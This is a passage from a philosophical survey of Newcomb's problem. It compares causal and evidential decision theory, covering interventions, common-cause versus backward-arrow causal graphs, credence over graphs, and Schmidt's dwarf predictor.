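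Stern rejects this average as a general rule, because an agent may know that some causes did not produce her decision while suspecting others. Suppose an obsession with Halloween tends to make children paint their skin and also gets them ostracised. If Moriah suspects that such an obsession caused her plan to paint her skin, she may be unsure whether she is intervening. The average would then make her worry about fatigue as well, though she knows that iron deficiency did not cause her plan. Stern (2019) offers a more general rule, on which the agent evaluates her intention to act under each hypothesis about what might have caused it.

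The rule conflicts with what almost everyone says about the smoking-gene case. If a smoker thinks the gene may have influenced her intention, the rule implies that the correlation with cancer gives her a reason to abstain. Stern accepts this consequence and points to a case of Andy Egan's in which the common intuition is the opposite. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she believes that only a psychopath would press it. If she regards pressing as an intervention and thinks it sufficiently unlikely that she is a psychopath, she should press, but most philosophers think she shouldn't.

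A two-boxer can also reject Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends two-boxing against imperfect predictors that could be built today, and requires participants to be free only in the ordinary sense, which need not involve indeterminism. Neal also stipulates that nothing a participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the forecast matches whatever she chooses, so she can't regard her decision as independent of the forecast. Neal derives two-boxing from Lewis's rule rather than from such independence. On this approach, the disagreement with EDT is about rational choice.

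Statisticians face a version of the same problem. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what could justify identifying actions with interventions, as structural causal models do. They start from models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, then look for assumptions, mainly about symmetry, that would justify interpreting those models causally.

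### Where an intervention could come from

Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for Meek and Glymour. One is that an intervention may not be available. In the common-cause model used so far, C alone determines B, and the predictor errs 1% of the time because C is hard to read. We can still perform surgery on this graph, but Meek and Glymour's rule requires an event I for the agent to condition on, and the model contains no such event.

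The agent can still have a choice. She lacks strong libertarian freedom, in which nothing beforehand determines what she does, but Schwarz doubts that this kind of freedom is coherent. Robots also face decisions, although almost nobody thinks they have libertarian freedom.

Suppose instead that the predictor reads C perfectly and the errors come from the agent. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles make her take one box 1% of the time, and both boxes another 1% of the time, whatever she was disposed to do. The forecast is still right 99% of the time about either choice. The fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention because they are exogenous, fix B and are independent of C. If the agent conditions on a fluctuation, her expected payoff is $500,000 when it makes her take one box and $501,000 when it makes her take both.

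She can use these figures to work out which twitch to hope for, but not what to decide, because the twitches are not under her control and don't respond to her beliefs or desires. This is Schwarz's second problem, that an event can be an intervention in the technical sense without being something the agent does.

Meek and Glymour's rule therefore requires a cause of the act that belongs to the agent and is independent of C. Deliberation is the natural candidate, but it is unlikely to be independent of C in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor succeeds by anticipating how people's deliberation will turn out.

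### When the agent is unsure of the chances

Schwarz's third problem, which builds on a point of Stern's, arises even if the agent is certain that she is intervening. The Markov condition constrains objective probabilities, or chances, but the agent acts on her credences, or degrees of belief, and she may not know the chances.

Take the graph I → A ← C → O, in which A is an act, O is an outcome that A does not affect, and C is a common cause of both. The agent is certain of this graph. She divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the chances. According to H1, I = 1 and O = 1 each have a chance of 0.9. According to H2, each has a chance of 0.1. Both hypotheses treat I and O as independent. Writing Cr for her credence, we have

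- Cr(O = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Cr(I = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Now suppose she learns that I = 1. This was much more likely under H1, so by Bayes' theorem

- Cr(H1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9
- Cr(H2 | I = 1) = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.1

Her credence in the outcome is then

Cr(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

It has risen from 0.5 to 0.82, although she is certain that the intervention has no effect on O and that the two are independent under both hypotheses. The intervention is evidence about which chances are true.

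Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem regards herself as intervening when she chooses. Let the intervention variable I have two values, one for each choice, and let O = 1 mean that the million is in the opaque box. Her credence that O = 1 is 0.82 given an intervention to one-box and 0.18 given an intervention to two-box. The expected value of one-boxing is then $820,000, and that of two-boxing is $181,000, including the $1,000 in the transparent box. If she follows Meek and Glymour's rule, she should take one box.

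There is nothing wrong with her beliefs. Stern illustrates this with two weather forecasters, exactly one of whom has the chances right. One gives a 0.8 chance of rain in New Orleans and a 0.8 chance of bad air in Shanghai. The other gives 0.4 for each, and both treat the two events as independent. If you trust them equally, your credence in bad air is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67, because the rain favours the first forecaster. You would be mistaken to ignore this evidence merely because the weather in one city doesn't affect the air in the other.

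Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, deals with the problem by changing the decision rule. The agent considers a set of causal hypotheses K, each consisting of a graph and the chances that go with it. She works out the value of intervening under each one, and averages using her unconditional credences:

U(b) = Σ Cr(K) · [Σ m · Pr_K(M = m | do(B = b))]

This is Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Under H1, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. Under H2, they are worth $100,000 and $101,000. Each hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.5 whichever act the agent is evaluating, so one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Stern also considers this version more practical than Lewis's, because nobody can entertain a complete dependency hypothesis, but an agent can work with a graph of a few variables, provided that it includes their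 common causes.

Schwarz replies that this rule guards against irrelevant correlations twice, once through the unconditional weights and again through do, and that the first safeguard is enough. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance, so one causal model can give the million a chance of 1 and another can give it a chance of 0. Within each model, conditioning on B cannot change the probability of the million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more without any appeal to interventions. The agent then doesn't need a cause of her choice that is independent of C, or an assurance that any such cause is her own doing. The result is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, and Schwarz concludes that the concept of an intervention is redundant.

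After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz came to doubt his earlier view. Causal models usually have to satisfy a Minimality Condition, which rules out any arrow that could be deleted without violating the Markov condition. If the million has a chance of 1 whatever values its causes take, the condition rules out the arrows from those causes. Letting the probability of the million vary with its causes would preserve the arrows, but it would also make the agent's choice evidence about the million again. In *IDT again*, Schwarz suggests that anyone using orthodox causal models must represent a Newcomb problem with a known success rate by a single hypothesis.

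If there is only one dependency hypothesis, the unconditional weights no longer separate the case where the million is in the box from the case where it isn't. Conditioning on the decision then favours one-boxing again, and only the do-operator can restore the argument for two-boxing. Schwarz doubts that the agent may use this operator, because she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. This is a problem for treating dependency hypotheses as causal models, but not for Lewis and Skyrms, whose hypotheses can include whether the million is in the box.

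Stern's later paper returns to Meek and Glymour's original rule and tries to rescue it by saying more about genuine choice. In Schwarz's example, I = 1 is evidence for H1 because the two hypotheses disagree about its chance. If both gave it a chance of 0.5, learning that I = 1 would leave H1 at 0.5, and the credence in O would stay at 0.5 too. Stern proves this in general. Suppose every chance distribution the agent considers gives the choice x the same chance c and makes it independent of y. If αᵢ is her credence in the i-th distribution, then

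Cr(x | y) = Σ αᵢ · c · Prᵢ(y) / Σ αᵢ · Prᵢ(y) = c

which is also her unconditional credence in x.

Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this. Chance Transparency requires the agent to be certain of the chances of her own options as she makes up her mind. Chance Indifference requires those chances to be equal, so that nothing inclines her towards one option over another. Transparency is enough for an ordinary Newcomb problem, and Indifference is meant to cover agents who already have evidence about the effects of their choice.

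Indifference is very demanding. People's upbringing, genes and personality often incline them to one option, and Stern grants that under this condition such people have no genuine choice. A committed causal decision theorist, who is almost certain to take both boxes, therefore seems not to be making a genuine choice when she takes them. Transparency avoids this consequence, but neither condition gives her any reason to believe that she is intervening. Stern isn't troubled by these objections. If the conditions are too strict, that might start a new argument against CDT from within the interventionist approach.

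### Interventions as conditional probabilities

So far, conditioning and intervening have looked like separate operations. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, shows that one can compute post-intervention probabilities from ordinary conditional ones. For the prediction in the common-cause graph, the formula is

Pr(P = p | do(B = b)) = Σ Pr(P = p | B = b, C = c) · Pr(C = c)

where the sum runs over the values of C. In the example with the muscle twitches, the predictor reads C perfectly. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is therefore 1 if she was disposed to one-box and 0 if she wasn't. Weighting these by the prior probabilities of C gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Ordinary conditioning on B uses the same two numbers but weights them by the probabilities of C given B, which are 0.99 and 0.01, and gives 0.99.

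The formula applies only if every combination of B and C has positive probability. If B follows C exactly, no one disposed to two-box ever takes one box, so one of the conditional probabilities is undefined. Huber notes that such gaps can occur and that one can then use the rules of the causal model itself instead. Huber also gives a version that conditions on all the exogenous variables, which requires knowing which variables are exogenous but not which graph connects them.

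Huber takes the result to show that CDT, as Meek and Glymour understand it, is a kind of EDT. An agent should condition on her total evidence, and often she knows not only that she takes one box but also that she brought this about by an intervention. If she knows this, EDT and CDT agree, but Stern says that in Newcomb's problem she has no reason to believe it. The formula also does not settle the old disagreement. It has the same structure as Skyrms's, with C as the factor outside the agent's influence, and an evidential decision theorist will ask why the weights on C should ignore the evidence that the act provides about C.

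Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up Meek and Glymour's proposal and concludes more generally that, whatever decision theory one prefers, one should use a causal model to make explicit the assumed causal structure and the question being asked. Stern agrees. An agent in Newcomb's problem might ask how much she can expect to receive given that she is someone who takes one box ($990,000), or how much she could expect if something unconnected with her disposition made her take one box ($500,000, with even odds on C). People who give different answers may have asked different questions, and the graph makes this easy to see. However, the graph doesn't settle which question the agent should ask when she is deciding what to do.

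Sjölander (2026) argues in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that such questions remain ambiguous unless one also separates the agent's beliefs from the facts, and criticises Hitchcock, among others, for not distinguishing subjective from objective probability. Sjölander proposes adding two variables to the causal model, one for the agent's own model of the situation and one for the decision theory she follows. EDT and CDT agents then both calculate expected utility from their own models, which may differ from the true one. One can then ask how well an agent with mistaken beliefs about the chances would do under either theory. In the common-cause graph, both theories still assume that no arrow runs from B to P.

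## Drawing an arrow from the decision back to the prediction

An arrow from B to P is enough to make CDT recommend one-boxing, and in some games such an arrow is plainly correct. Suppose a clerk watches the agent choose, fills the opaque box while it is still closed, and then hands over whatever she chose. The clerk puts in $1,000,000 after seeing her choose one box and nothing after seeing her choose both, but misreads the screen 1% of the time. If P stands for what the clerk thinks she did, the graph is

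B → P, P → M, B → M

The agent should take one box, and causal decision theorists have no reason to disagree. The proposal uses the same graph for Newcomb's problem, where P is the predictor's earlier forecast and the arrow from B to P points back in time.

The graph gives the factorisation

Pr(B, P, M) = Pr(B) · Pr(P | B) · Pr(M | B, P)

B has no incoming arrows to delete, so surgery only drops the factor Pr(B) and sets B to b in the others:

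Pr(P, M | do(B = b)) = Pr(P | b) · Pr(M | b, P)

The factor Pr(P | b), which contains the predictor's accuracy, remains after the intervention. The probability of a one-boxing prediction is therefore 0.99 under do(one-box) and 0.01 under do(two-box), so CDT gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

CDT's rule is the same as before, but on this graph the forecast depends causally on the act. The dominance argument therefore fails, even though two-boxing still pays $1,000 more for each possible forecast. Taking both boxes gains the agent $1,000 but lowers her chance of the million by 0.98, an expected loss of $980,000.

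### The same probabilities, different interventions

If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.5, the backward-arrow graph gives a probability of 0.495 to each of the two combinations in which the prediction matches the choice, and 0.005 to each of the other two. The common-cause graph gave the same probabilities.

Common-cause models in which M depends only on B and P can produce exactly the same joint distributions over B, P and M as backward-arrow models. Given any such common-cause model, one can calculate Pr(B) and Pr(P | B) and use them as the factors of a backward-arrow model. To convert a backward-arrow model into a common-cause model, one can give C the same probabilities as B, set B equal to C, and make P depend on C as it previously depended on B. We therefore could not tell which graph is right from any record of choices, predictions and payouts, however long.

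The graphs differ only over interventions. With even odds on C, they give these figures:

| | Common-cause graph | Backward-arrow graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(one-boxing forecast, given B = one-box) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pr(one-boxing forecast, given B = two-box) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pr(one-boxing forecast, given do(one-box)) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Pr(one-boxing forecast, given do(two-box)) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| CDT's value for one-boxing | $500,000 | $990,000 |
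| CDT's value for two-boxing | $501,000 | $11,000 |

This is why *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines the do operator only for distributions that come with a causal graph. The joint probabilities determine only the top two rows of the table.

Neal describes a case in which a predictor has a good record without any arrow from decision to prediction. Half the participants use a random device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that makes them one-box with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee what any device will do, so it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. Its forecasts are correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. An observer who sees only choices and forecasts would see the same pattern that a backward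 arrow with 80% accuracy would produce. But a participant who knows she is in the first group can work out that the forecast was one-boxing, and that forecast stays the same whatever her device does.

Data on an earlier cause, C, can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses, provided the choice sometimes differs from the one C favors. In those cases, the forecast should match the actual choice if C influences the choice and the choice influences the forecast, but it should match the choice C favors if C influences the choice and the forecast separately.

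### The seized hand

Drawing the arrow therefore makes a factual claim about what would happen if something interfered with the choice. Suppose the predictor has filled the boxes, and then something it had no access to takes control of the agent's hand. Would the contents of the opaque box match what the hand did?

On the backward-arrow graph, the boxes' contents would match the forced choice 99% of the time. Suppose an outside power waits until the predictor has prepared 1,000 boxes, then makes each of the 1,000 agents take only one box. About 990 of the prepared boxes would contain the million. If it made the agents take both boxes instead, about 10 would contain the million, even though the predictor prepared them before the intervention. On the common-cause graph with even odds on C, about 500 would contain the million either way.

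In *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter asks another whether the million would be in the box in the following case. The predictor is sure that someone is a one-boxer and puts the million in the box. A mind-controller called Mentok then takes over and forces that person to take both boxes. The other commenter answers that the million is there if the predictor couldn't foresee Mentok. If it could, the box is empty, but then the earlier state that the predictor examined must have included Mentok as well as the agent.

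This answer seems right, and it also explains why a foreseen seizure is no evidence for the arrow. Let H be whatever in the earlier state leads to the seizure. If the predictor can read H, then H is another common cause of the forecast and the hand's movement, so the two will match even though neither causes the other. A drug trial goes wrong in the same way if whatever determines who gets the drug also affects their health by another route. An intervention on B has to be unconnected with P except through B, so the test must use something that the predictor could not read.

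The first commenter objects that the test is illegitimate because a predictor that Mentok can fool is not perfect, and the problem specified a perfect one. If the predictor has access to everything that could affect the choice, nothing qualifies as an intervention and nobody can run the test, even in principle. But this objection only removes the cases in which the two graphs would lead us to expect different results, so it doesn't establish the arrow.

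A predictor who is right 99% of the time need not have such complete access, and its errors may be informative. In the version of the problem with muscle twitches, the predictor reads the disposition perfectly and errs only when a twitch overrides it. The twitch changes the hand's movement without changing the disposition. The contents of the box match the disposition and not the movement, so the backward arrow is false in that version. If the predictor errs by misreading C instead, its errors are not informative, because the choice never departed from C.

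The same forum discussion describes a version of the test that an agent could run herself. She commits to measuring a quantum system whose result nothing earlier determines, and to taking one box on one result and both on the other. A predictor working from earlier facts could not reliably predict her choice, but one with a backward link to the choice could. One reply is that the predictor might invite only people whose choices don't depend on quantum effects. That would protect its record, but it would also exclude the trials that could show whether the arrow exists.

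### How much of the graph the story settles

Perhaps the story of Newcomb's problem leaves the choice of graph open. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that it does and that this is the source of the whole dispute. They use Bayes nets, which are graphs with a matching factorisation of the probabilities, and start from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution of choice and forecast:

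- Pr(B, P) = Pr(B) · Pr(P | B)
- Pr(B, P) = Pr(P) · Pr(B | P)

They associate each factorisation with a character with a particular view of the game. "Fearful" uses the factorisation that begins with Pr(B). The agent sets Pr(B), the predictor sets its accuracy Pr(P | B), and neither can affect what the other sets. The agent does best by one-boxing with certainty. "Realist" uses the factorisation that begins with Pr(P). The predictor sets Pr(P), and the agent sets Pr(B | P). She doesn't know the forecast, so she has to make Pr(B | P) the same for both forecasts. She then does best by two-boxing with certainty.

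Wolpert and Benford prove that one cannot play both games at once. With the 99% predictor, let z be the probability that the agent one-boxes. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the odds that she one-boxes are 0.99z to 0.01(1 − z). If it forecasts two-boxing, they are 0.01z to 0.99(1 − z). Unless z is 0 or 1, the first odds are 99 × 99 = 9,801 times the second, but Realist requires them to be equal. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call stipulating a perfect predictor a red herring. On their view, each game has one correct answer, and Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies which game it is about.

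Li and Zenker reach a similar diagnosis in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, a Synthese paper whose abstract appears in *New publication in Synthese*, an announcement by the research centre ICFO. They hold that the original problem lacks causal information and that adding it leaves a single rational choice. In their proof, one-boxers are committed to Pr(P | B) ≠ Pr(P), because the forecast (P) is accurate, and two-boxers to Pr(B | P) = Pr(B), because the choice (B) is causally independent of the forecast. These can't both be true, since if B is independent of P then P is independent of B.

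Both arguments assume that two-boxers believe the choice and the prediction are statistically independent. They are independent in the bare graph, B → M ← P, but in the common-cause graph they are strongly correlated even though neither causes the other. Neal makes this objection to Wolpert and Benford, adding that treating the two as statistically independent leaves out the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. A model with only two variables can't include a common cause of them. Two-boxers do use unconditional probabilities for the prediction when they evaluate acts, but this is a decision rule and doesn't commit them to believing that the predictor guesses at random.

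Wolpert and Benford's solution seems to need a concept of causation, although they present it as needing none. It assumes that the agent can vary Pr(B) while Pr(P | B) stays fixed. This is an assumption about how the forecast would respond if her choice changed, which makes it a claim about an intervention. They also point out that their analysis contains no time variable, so it applies even if the "prediction" comes after the choice or the predictor just watches, as in the game with the clerk. CDT recommends one-boxing in that game because the choice affects what goes into the box. If the probabilities are the same in both games but CDT's advice differs, the advice must depend on something other than those probabilities.

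Nozick's story supplies some of this missing information by ruling out the arrow from B to P. It doesn't specify how the predictor works or where its errors come from, so it is compatible with several common-cause graphs. A description that mentioned only "a reliable predictor", and not how or when it operates, would not rule out the arrow from B to P.

### The argument from a perfect predictor

Some participants in forum discussions of the problem argue that a perfect predictor requires the arrow. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

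1. The problem guarantees that the forecast matches the choice, whatever the agent chooses.
2. CDT evaluates a choice by surgery on B.
3. A graph of the problem is correct only if the links that the problem guarantees survive this surgery.
4. If P is not a descendant of B, surgery on B leaves the probability of P the same for every choice, so the match does not survive.

So P is a descendant of B. The argument is valid, and it also works for the 99% predictor if we replace "matches" with "matches with probability 0.99".

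The guarantee that the forecast matches "whatever the agent chooses" can mean two things. It may mean that Pr(P = b | B = b) is 1 for each choice b, which the common-cause graph can satisfy. Or it may mean that the forecast would match even if an intervention set the choice, so that Pr(P = b | do(B = b)) is 1. The argument works only if the guarantee has the second meaning, but a predictor's record supports only the first. Someone who builds the second into the problem has already assumed the arrow from the decision to the prediction. Neal also doubts that the perfect case deserves much weight, since it is hard to see how a participant could be absolutely certain that the predictor is perfect.

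An evidential decision theorist would reject surgery as a way of evaluating choices, and can recommend one-boxing on the common-cause graph without redrawing it. Even someone sympathetic to interventions might do the same, as Stern does when the predictor is right in every possible case. If surgery breaks a link that ought to hold, the mistake may be using surgery.

The demand that guaranteed links survive surgery is the most doubtful part of the argument, because surgery is meant to break some links. Suppose that everyone with the smoking gene smokes and nobody else does. Smokers are then guaranteed to have the gene, but surgery on smoking breaks that link. If guaranteed links had to survive surgery, the gene would have to be a descendant of smoking, and hardly anyone would accept that smoking causes a person to have been born with a gene.

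One reason to draw the backward arrow is that the common-cause graph can allow outcomes that the problem excludes. With a perfect predictor and even odds on the forecast, surgery on that graph gives a probability of 0.5 to taking one box and finding it empty. *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) develops a related difficulty for agents who think that their choices may be predetermined. Such an agent has to consider inconsistent pairs of acts and states, to which she can't assign sensible utilities. The reasoning that supports two-boxing still gives some of these pairs a positive causal probability, so her expected utilities are undefined. This is a serious problem for CDT, but it doesn't show which way the arrows run.

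If every arrow stands for a cause, it follows from the definition of surgery that the match survives only if P is a descendant of B. One could deny this only by adding non-causal links that surgery leaves in place.

A defender of the arrow in *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* tries to defend it without the demand about surgery. This commenter argues that if the prediction rests on some third thing, that thing is either the choice in disguise or something that could differ from the choice, in which case the agent could fool the predictor. If it is the choice in disguise, B and P are one variable, and the graph reduces to a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The opposing commenter describes a predictor who recorded the position and momentum of every atom a million years ago and computed the choice from them. One chain of causes runs from the atoms through the predictor's computer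 to the money, and another through the agent's thoughts to her choice. The ancient atoms determine her choice, but they are not the choice itself.

The first commenter tests for causation by asking what else has to change if we change X. In a deterministic world, the agent could have chosen differently only if the atoms had been different, and then the prediction would have been different too. But on this test the choice also causes the state of the atoms a million years ago, and every event causes whatever determined it. The graph would then need arrows in both directions between C and B, but the definition of surgery that CDT uses here applies only to graphs without loops. The two commenters end up agreeing that they mean different things by "cause", and that CDT recommends one-boxing on the broader meaning. It is a separate question whether some defensible meaning makes the choice a cause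 of the prediction without making it a cause of everything that led to it.

### When intervening and conditioning coincide

On the backward-arrow graph, CDT and EDT agree exactly. This follows from the fact that B is exogenous. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the other variables. Since B has no parents, the joint distribution is

Pr(b, x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(b) · Π Pr(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

To condition on B = b, divide by Pr(b), assuming that it isn't zero:

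Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | b) = Π Pr(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the truncated factorisation, which defines Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | do(B = b)). Conditioning on an exogenous act and intervening on it therefore give the same probabilities for all the other variables, so CDT and EDT must rank the acts the same way.

One can always find a graph on which this happens. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution breaks up as

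Pr(b) · Pr(x₁ | b) · Pr(x₂ | b, x₁) · …

with the act first. The corresponding graph has no arrows into the act and may have arrows from it to everything else. It contains no loops and fits the probabilities perfectly. Someone who was free to draw arrows in this way could turn CDT into EDT in every decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that surgery preserves a correlation between the act and another variable only if, according to the graph, the act causes it. CDT therefore differs from EDT only as long as something restricts which correlations may become arrows.

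Without a restriction on which arrows may be drawn, we could replace S ← G → L in the smoking gene case with S → G → L, so that smoking causes the gene. Both graphs can fit the same probabilities, so no data on the three variables count against the change. Surgery on smoking would then give a cancer risk of 0.42 for smokers and 0.18 for abstainers, the same as conditioning, and CDT would advise against smoking.

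Most people who want to draw an arrow from the choice to the prediction do not want to draw one from smoking to the gene, so they need a rule that allows the first arrow and forbids the second.

The rule that causes come before their effects forbids both arrows. A rule based on the strength of the correlation doesn't separate the cases, because we can make the gene as reliable a sign of smoking as the forecast is of the choice. Such a rule would also need a cut-off. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, one-boxing is worth $600,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $401,000, yet Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy. Neal thinks that many people would take one. Nothing in CDT determines where the cut-off should fall between 60% and 99%.

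A more promising rule is based on how the correlation arises. We might draw an arrow from an act to an earlier event whenever the event was a response to a forecast of the act. One commenter in the forum discussion says that the predictor studies the agent to find out what she will decide, whereas nothing similar links a decision to the genes. Another imagines a predictor who examines an embryo, works out whether the person will smoke, and if so inserts a gene that will probably give her cancer. The statistics could be the same as before, but this is Newcomb's problem with cancer in place of an empty box, and the commenter thinks that abstaining is arguably correct.

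This rule separates the ordinary gene from the prediction, and it probably captures what many one-boxers have in mind. But it doesn't fit what surgery on the act is meant to represent. If something the predictor couldn't foresee moved a person's hand to light a cigarette, no gene would appear in her cells, and if it moved her hand to take only the opaque box, no money would appear inside. An arrow drawn under this rule may describe a real and important relation between the agent's decision-making and the prediction, but it misdescribes what would happen if an intervention set the act.

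The seized-hand test could serve as the rule for drawing arrows. It gives arrows the meaning that surgery requires, and allows an arrow from the act to the earlier event only if the event would still match the act even when the act came about in a way no predictor could foresee. This rules out an arrow from smoking to the gene. It also rules out an arrow from the choice to the prediction, unless the predictor has some access to the future, which it lacks in Nozick's story.

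### An agent who is unsure which graph is right

An agent might think the backward arrow very unlikely without ruling it out. Let r be her credence in the backward-arrow graph, and 1 − r her credence in the common-cause graph. Stern's version of CDT, which Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* writes out in full, covers this kind of uncertainty by averaging over the causal models. If q is the probability of a one-boxing forecast on the common-cause graph, this gives

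- U(one-box) = r · 990,000 + (1 − r) · 1,000,000q
- U(two-box) = r · 11,000 + (1 − r) · (1,000,000q + 1,000)

The terms in q cancel when we subtract, and one-boxing is better when

979,000r > 1,000(1 − r)

that is, when r > 1/980, or about 0.00102. An agent with a credence of 1% in the backward arrow is already well past this point. With q at 0.5, she values one-boxing at $504,900 and two-boxing at $496,100.

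This is the counterpart of the 979/980 threshold for an agent who is unsure whether she is intervening. The backward-arrow graph gives the same values as conditioning, so the arithmetic is the same.

The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. For a predictor with accuracy a, it is 0.001/(2a − 1), which is 0.005 at 60% accuracy and 0.05 at 51%. In the smoking case, where the pleasure is worth 1 and the illness −20, CDT would recommend against smoking only if the agent's credence that smoking causes the gene exceeded about 0.21. It therefore takes much less doubt about the graph to change CDT's recommendation in the two-box case than in the smoking case.

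The predictor's record can't raise r if the only hypotheses are the two graphs with the numbers used here. Both graphs give every sequence of choices and forecasts the same probability, so by Bayes' theorem the record doesn't change the agent's relative credences in them. The record can raise r if the agent is also unsure how accurate an ordinary predictor could be. Suppose she starts with a credence of one in a million in a backward link that would guarantee 99% accuracy, and thinks that, without such a link, there is a one in 10,000 chance that a predictor using ordinary methods could be that accurate. Once a long record convinces her that the accuracy really is 99%, the odds on the backward link rise to about 1 to 100, which is high enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

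A two-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem stipulates that there is no backward causation, so r is zero and an agent who doubts this is considering a different problem. This is a fair defence of what CDT recommends in Nozick's case, but it is less help to someone who actually meets such a predictor, since nobody can stipulate the causal structure of the real world. Sjölander gives a stronger reason for omitting the arrow from act to prediction: the prediction comes first, so the act's affecting it is logically impossible. If that is right, r should be zero for everyone. But an agent who thinks a backward link is merely far-fetched must still judge whether its probability is below one in 980.

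## Whether a choice can count as a cause of an earlier prediction

Sjölander left out the backward arrow on the grounds that an act logically cannot affect something earlier. That is correct only if causes must come before their effects, and accounts of causation differ on whether they must.

### Accounts with and without a clause about time

In Spohn's formal framework, a cause must by definition come before its effect. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if X comes before Y and changes Y's probability when we hold fixed everything else that came before Y. The choice B comes after the prediction P, so B cannot be a cause of P, however good the predictor's record. On this definition, an agent can give probability zero to a causal arrow from B back to P.

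But defining causes as earlier than their effects doesn't explain why the order should matter. Price and Weslake (2009), in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, want an account that explains why causes typically come before their effects but allows that they might not always. They quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who asked why we should make temporal precedence a defining property of a cause. If CDT excludes an arrow from the choice back to the prediction purely by definition, a one-boxer can ask why the meaning of the word "cause" should settle how many boxes to take.

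The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account does not require a cause to come before its effect. X is a cause of Y, in the sense that matters here, if some possible intervention on X would change the probability of Y. The intervention need not be a human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a causal process that is exogenous in the right way. Whether the choice B causes the prediction P therefore depends on whether the prediction would still match the choice if something the predictor couldn't foresee had forced that choice (the seized-hand test).

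Stern examines what the assumption about time adds to this account in *Causal concepts and temporal ordering*, a 2021 paper whose abstract appears in Duke University's *Reuben E Stern*, a list of publications. If causes do come first, Stern argues, we can work out what causes what from the temporal order and the probabilities, without considering interventions. Given that X came before Y, we ask whether the two are correlated conditional on some possible history of the world up to X. In the smoking case, a full history includes whether the person has the gene, and once we know that, smoking tells us nothing more about cancer. (Stern sets aside cases in which the history already fixes X, since X could not then be correlated with anything.)

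The assumption that causes come before their effects is especially useful to an agent who wants to know whether she may reason by dominance. She can then conclude that her choice does not cause the prediction just from knowing that the predictor acted first. Without the assumption, she has to judge what an intervention would do, and she may have no way of performing one.

### Schmidt's dwarfs

In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Schmidt (1998) describes a predictor that uses no time travel or faster-than-light signals, and argues that the player's choice still influences the past. The story is set in a classical, deterministic universe. The player finds two boxes on her kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000, which she may take or leave. The other is hers in any case, and holds a cheque for either £1,000,000 or nothing. This second cheque is too small for any human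 instrument to detect.

The predictors are "dwarfs", far smaller than the particles that make up human bodies. They measure these particles accurately enough to calculate what a person will do up to 24 hours ahead, and they write the tiny cheque about a day before she chooses. Thousands of people have already played. Everyone who left the £1,000 collected a million, and everyone who took it found the other cheque worthless.

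The dwarfs can also nudge our particles, but a nudge takes at least 24 hours and one minute to grow into anything a human could notice, so they can't tell the player before she decides what they have written. The same delay rules out causal loops. If a choice influences the dwarfs' earlier actions, it reaches back at most 24 hours, and any result of those actions takes longer than that to reach the human scale.

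Schmidt accepts that two features of the story count against backward causation: no matter or energy travels into the past, and an earlier configuration of particles produces both the prediction and the choice. But leaving the £1,000 seems to be a means of having had the million written on the cheque, and we might also hold the player responsible for the prediction. Suppose the predictors are robots that kill a dwarf if they foresee that the player will take the £1,000. She knows this and still takes it, to buy a car. Schmidt thinks a court would convict her of causing the death. A technician who could follow every particle might prefer to say that the earlier configuration caused both events, but most people would explain the killing by the player's greed. Schmidt concludes that, for ordinary human purposes, it is correct to draw a causal arrow from the choice back to the prediction.

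If the player's decision begins the chain that leads to the prediction, B is exogenous and CDT and EDT agree. Because the dwarfs are never wrong, leaving the £1,000 is worth £1,000,000 under both theories, and taking it is worth £1,000. The theories would still agree if we added the earlier particles as a cause of B, as long as the particles affected the prediction only through B. But the dwarfs measure the particles directly, which suggests a separate arrow from the particles to the prediction.

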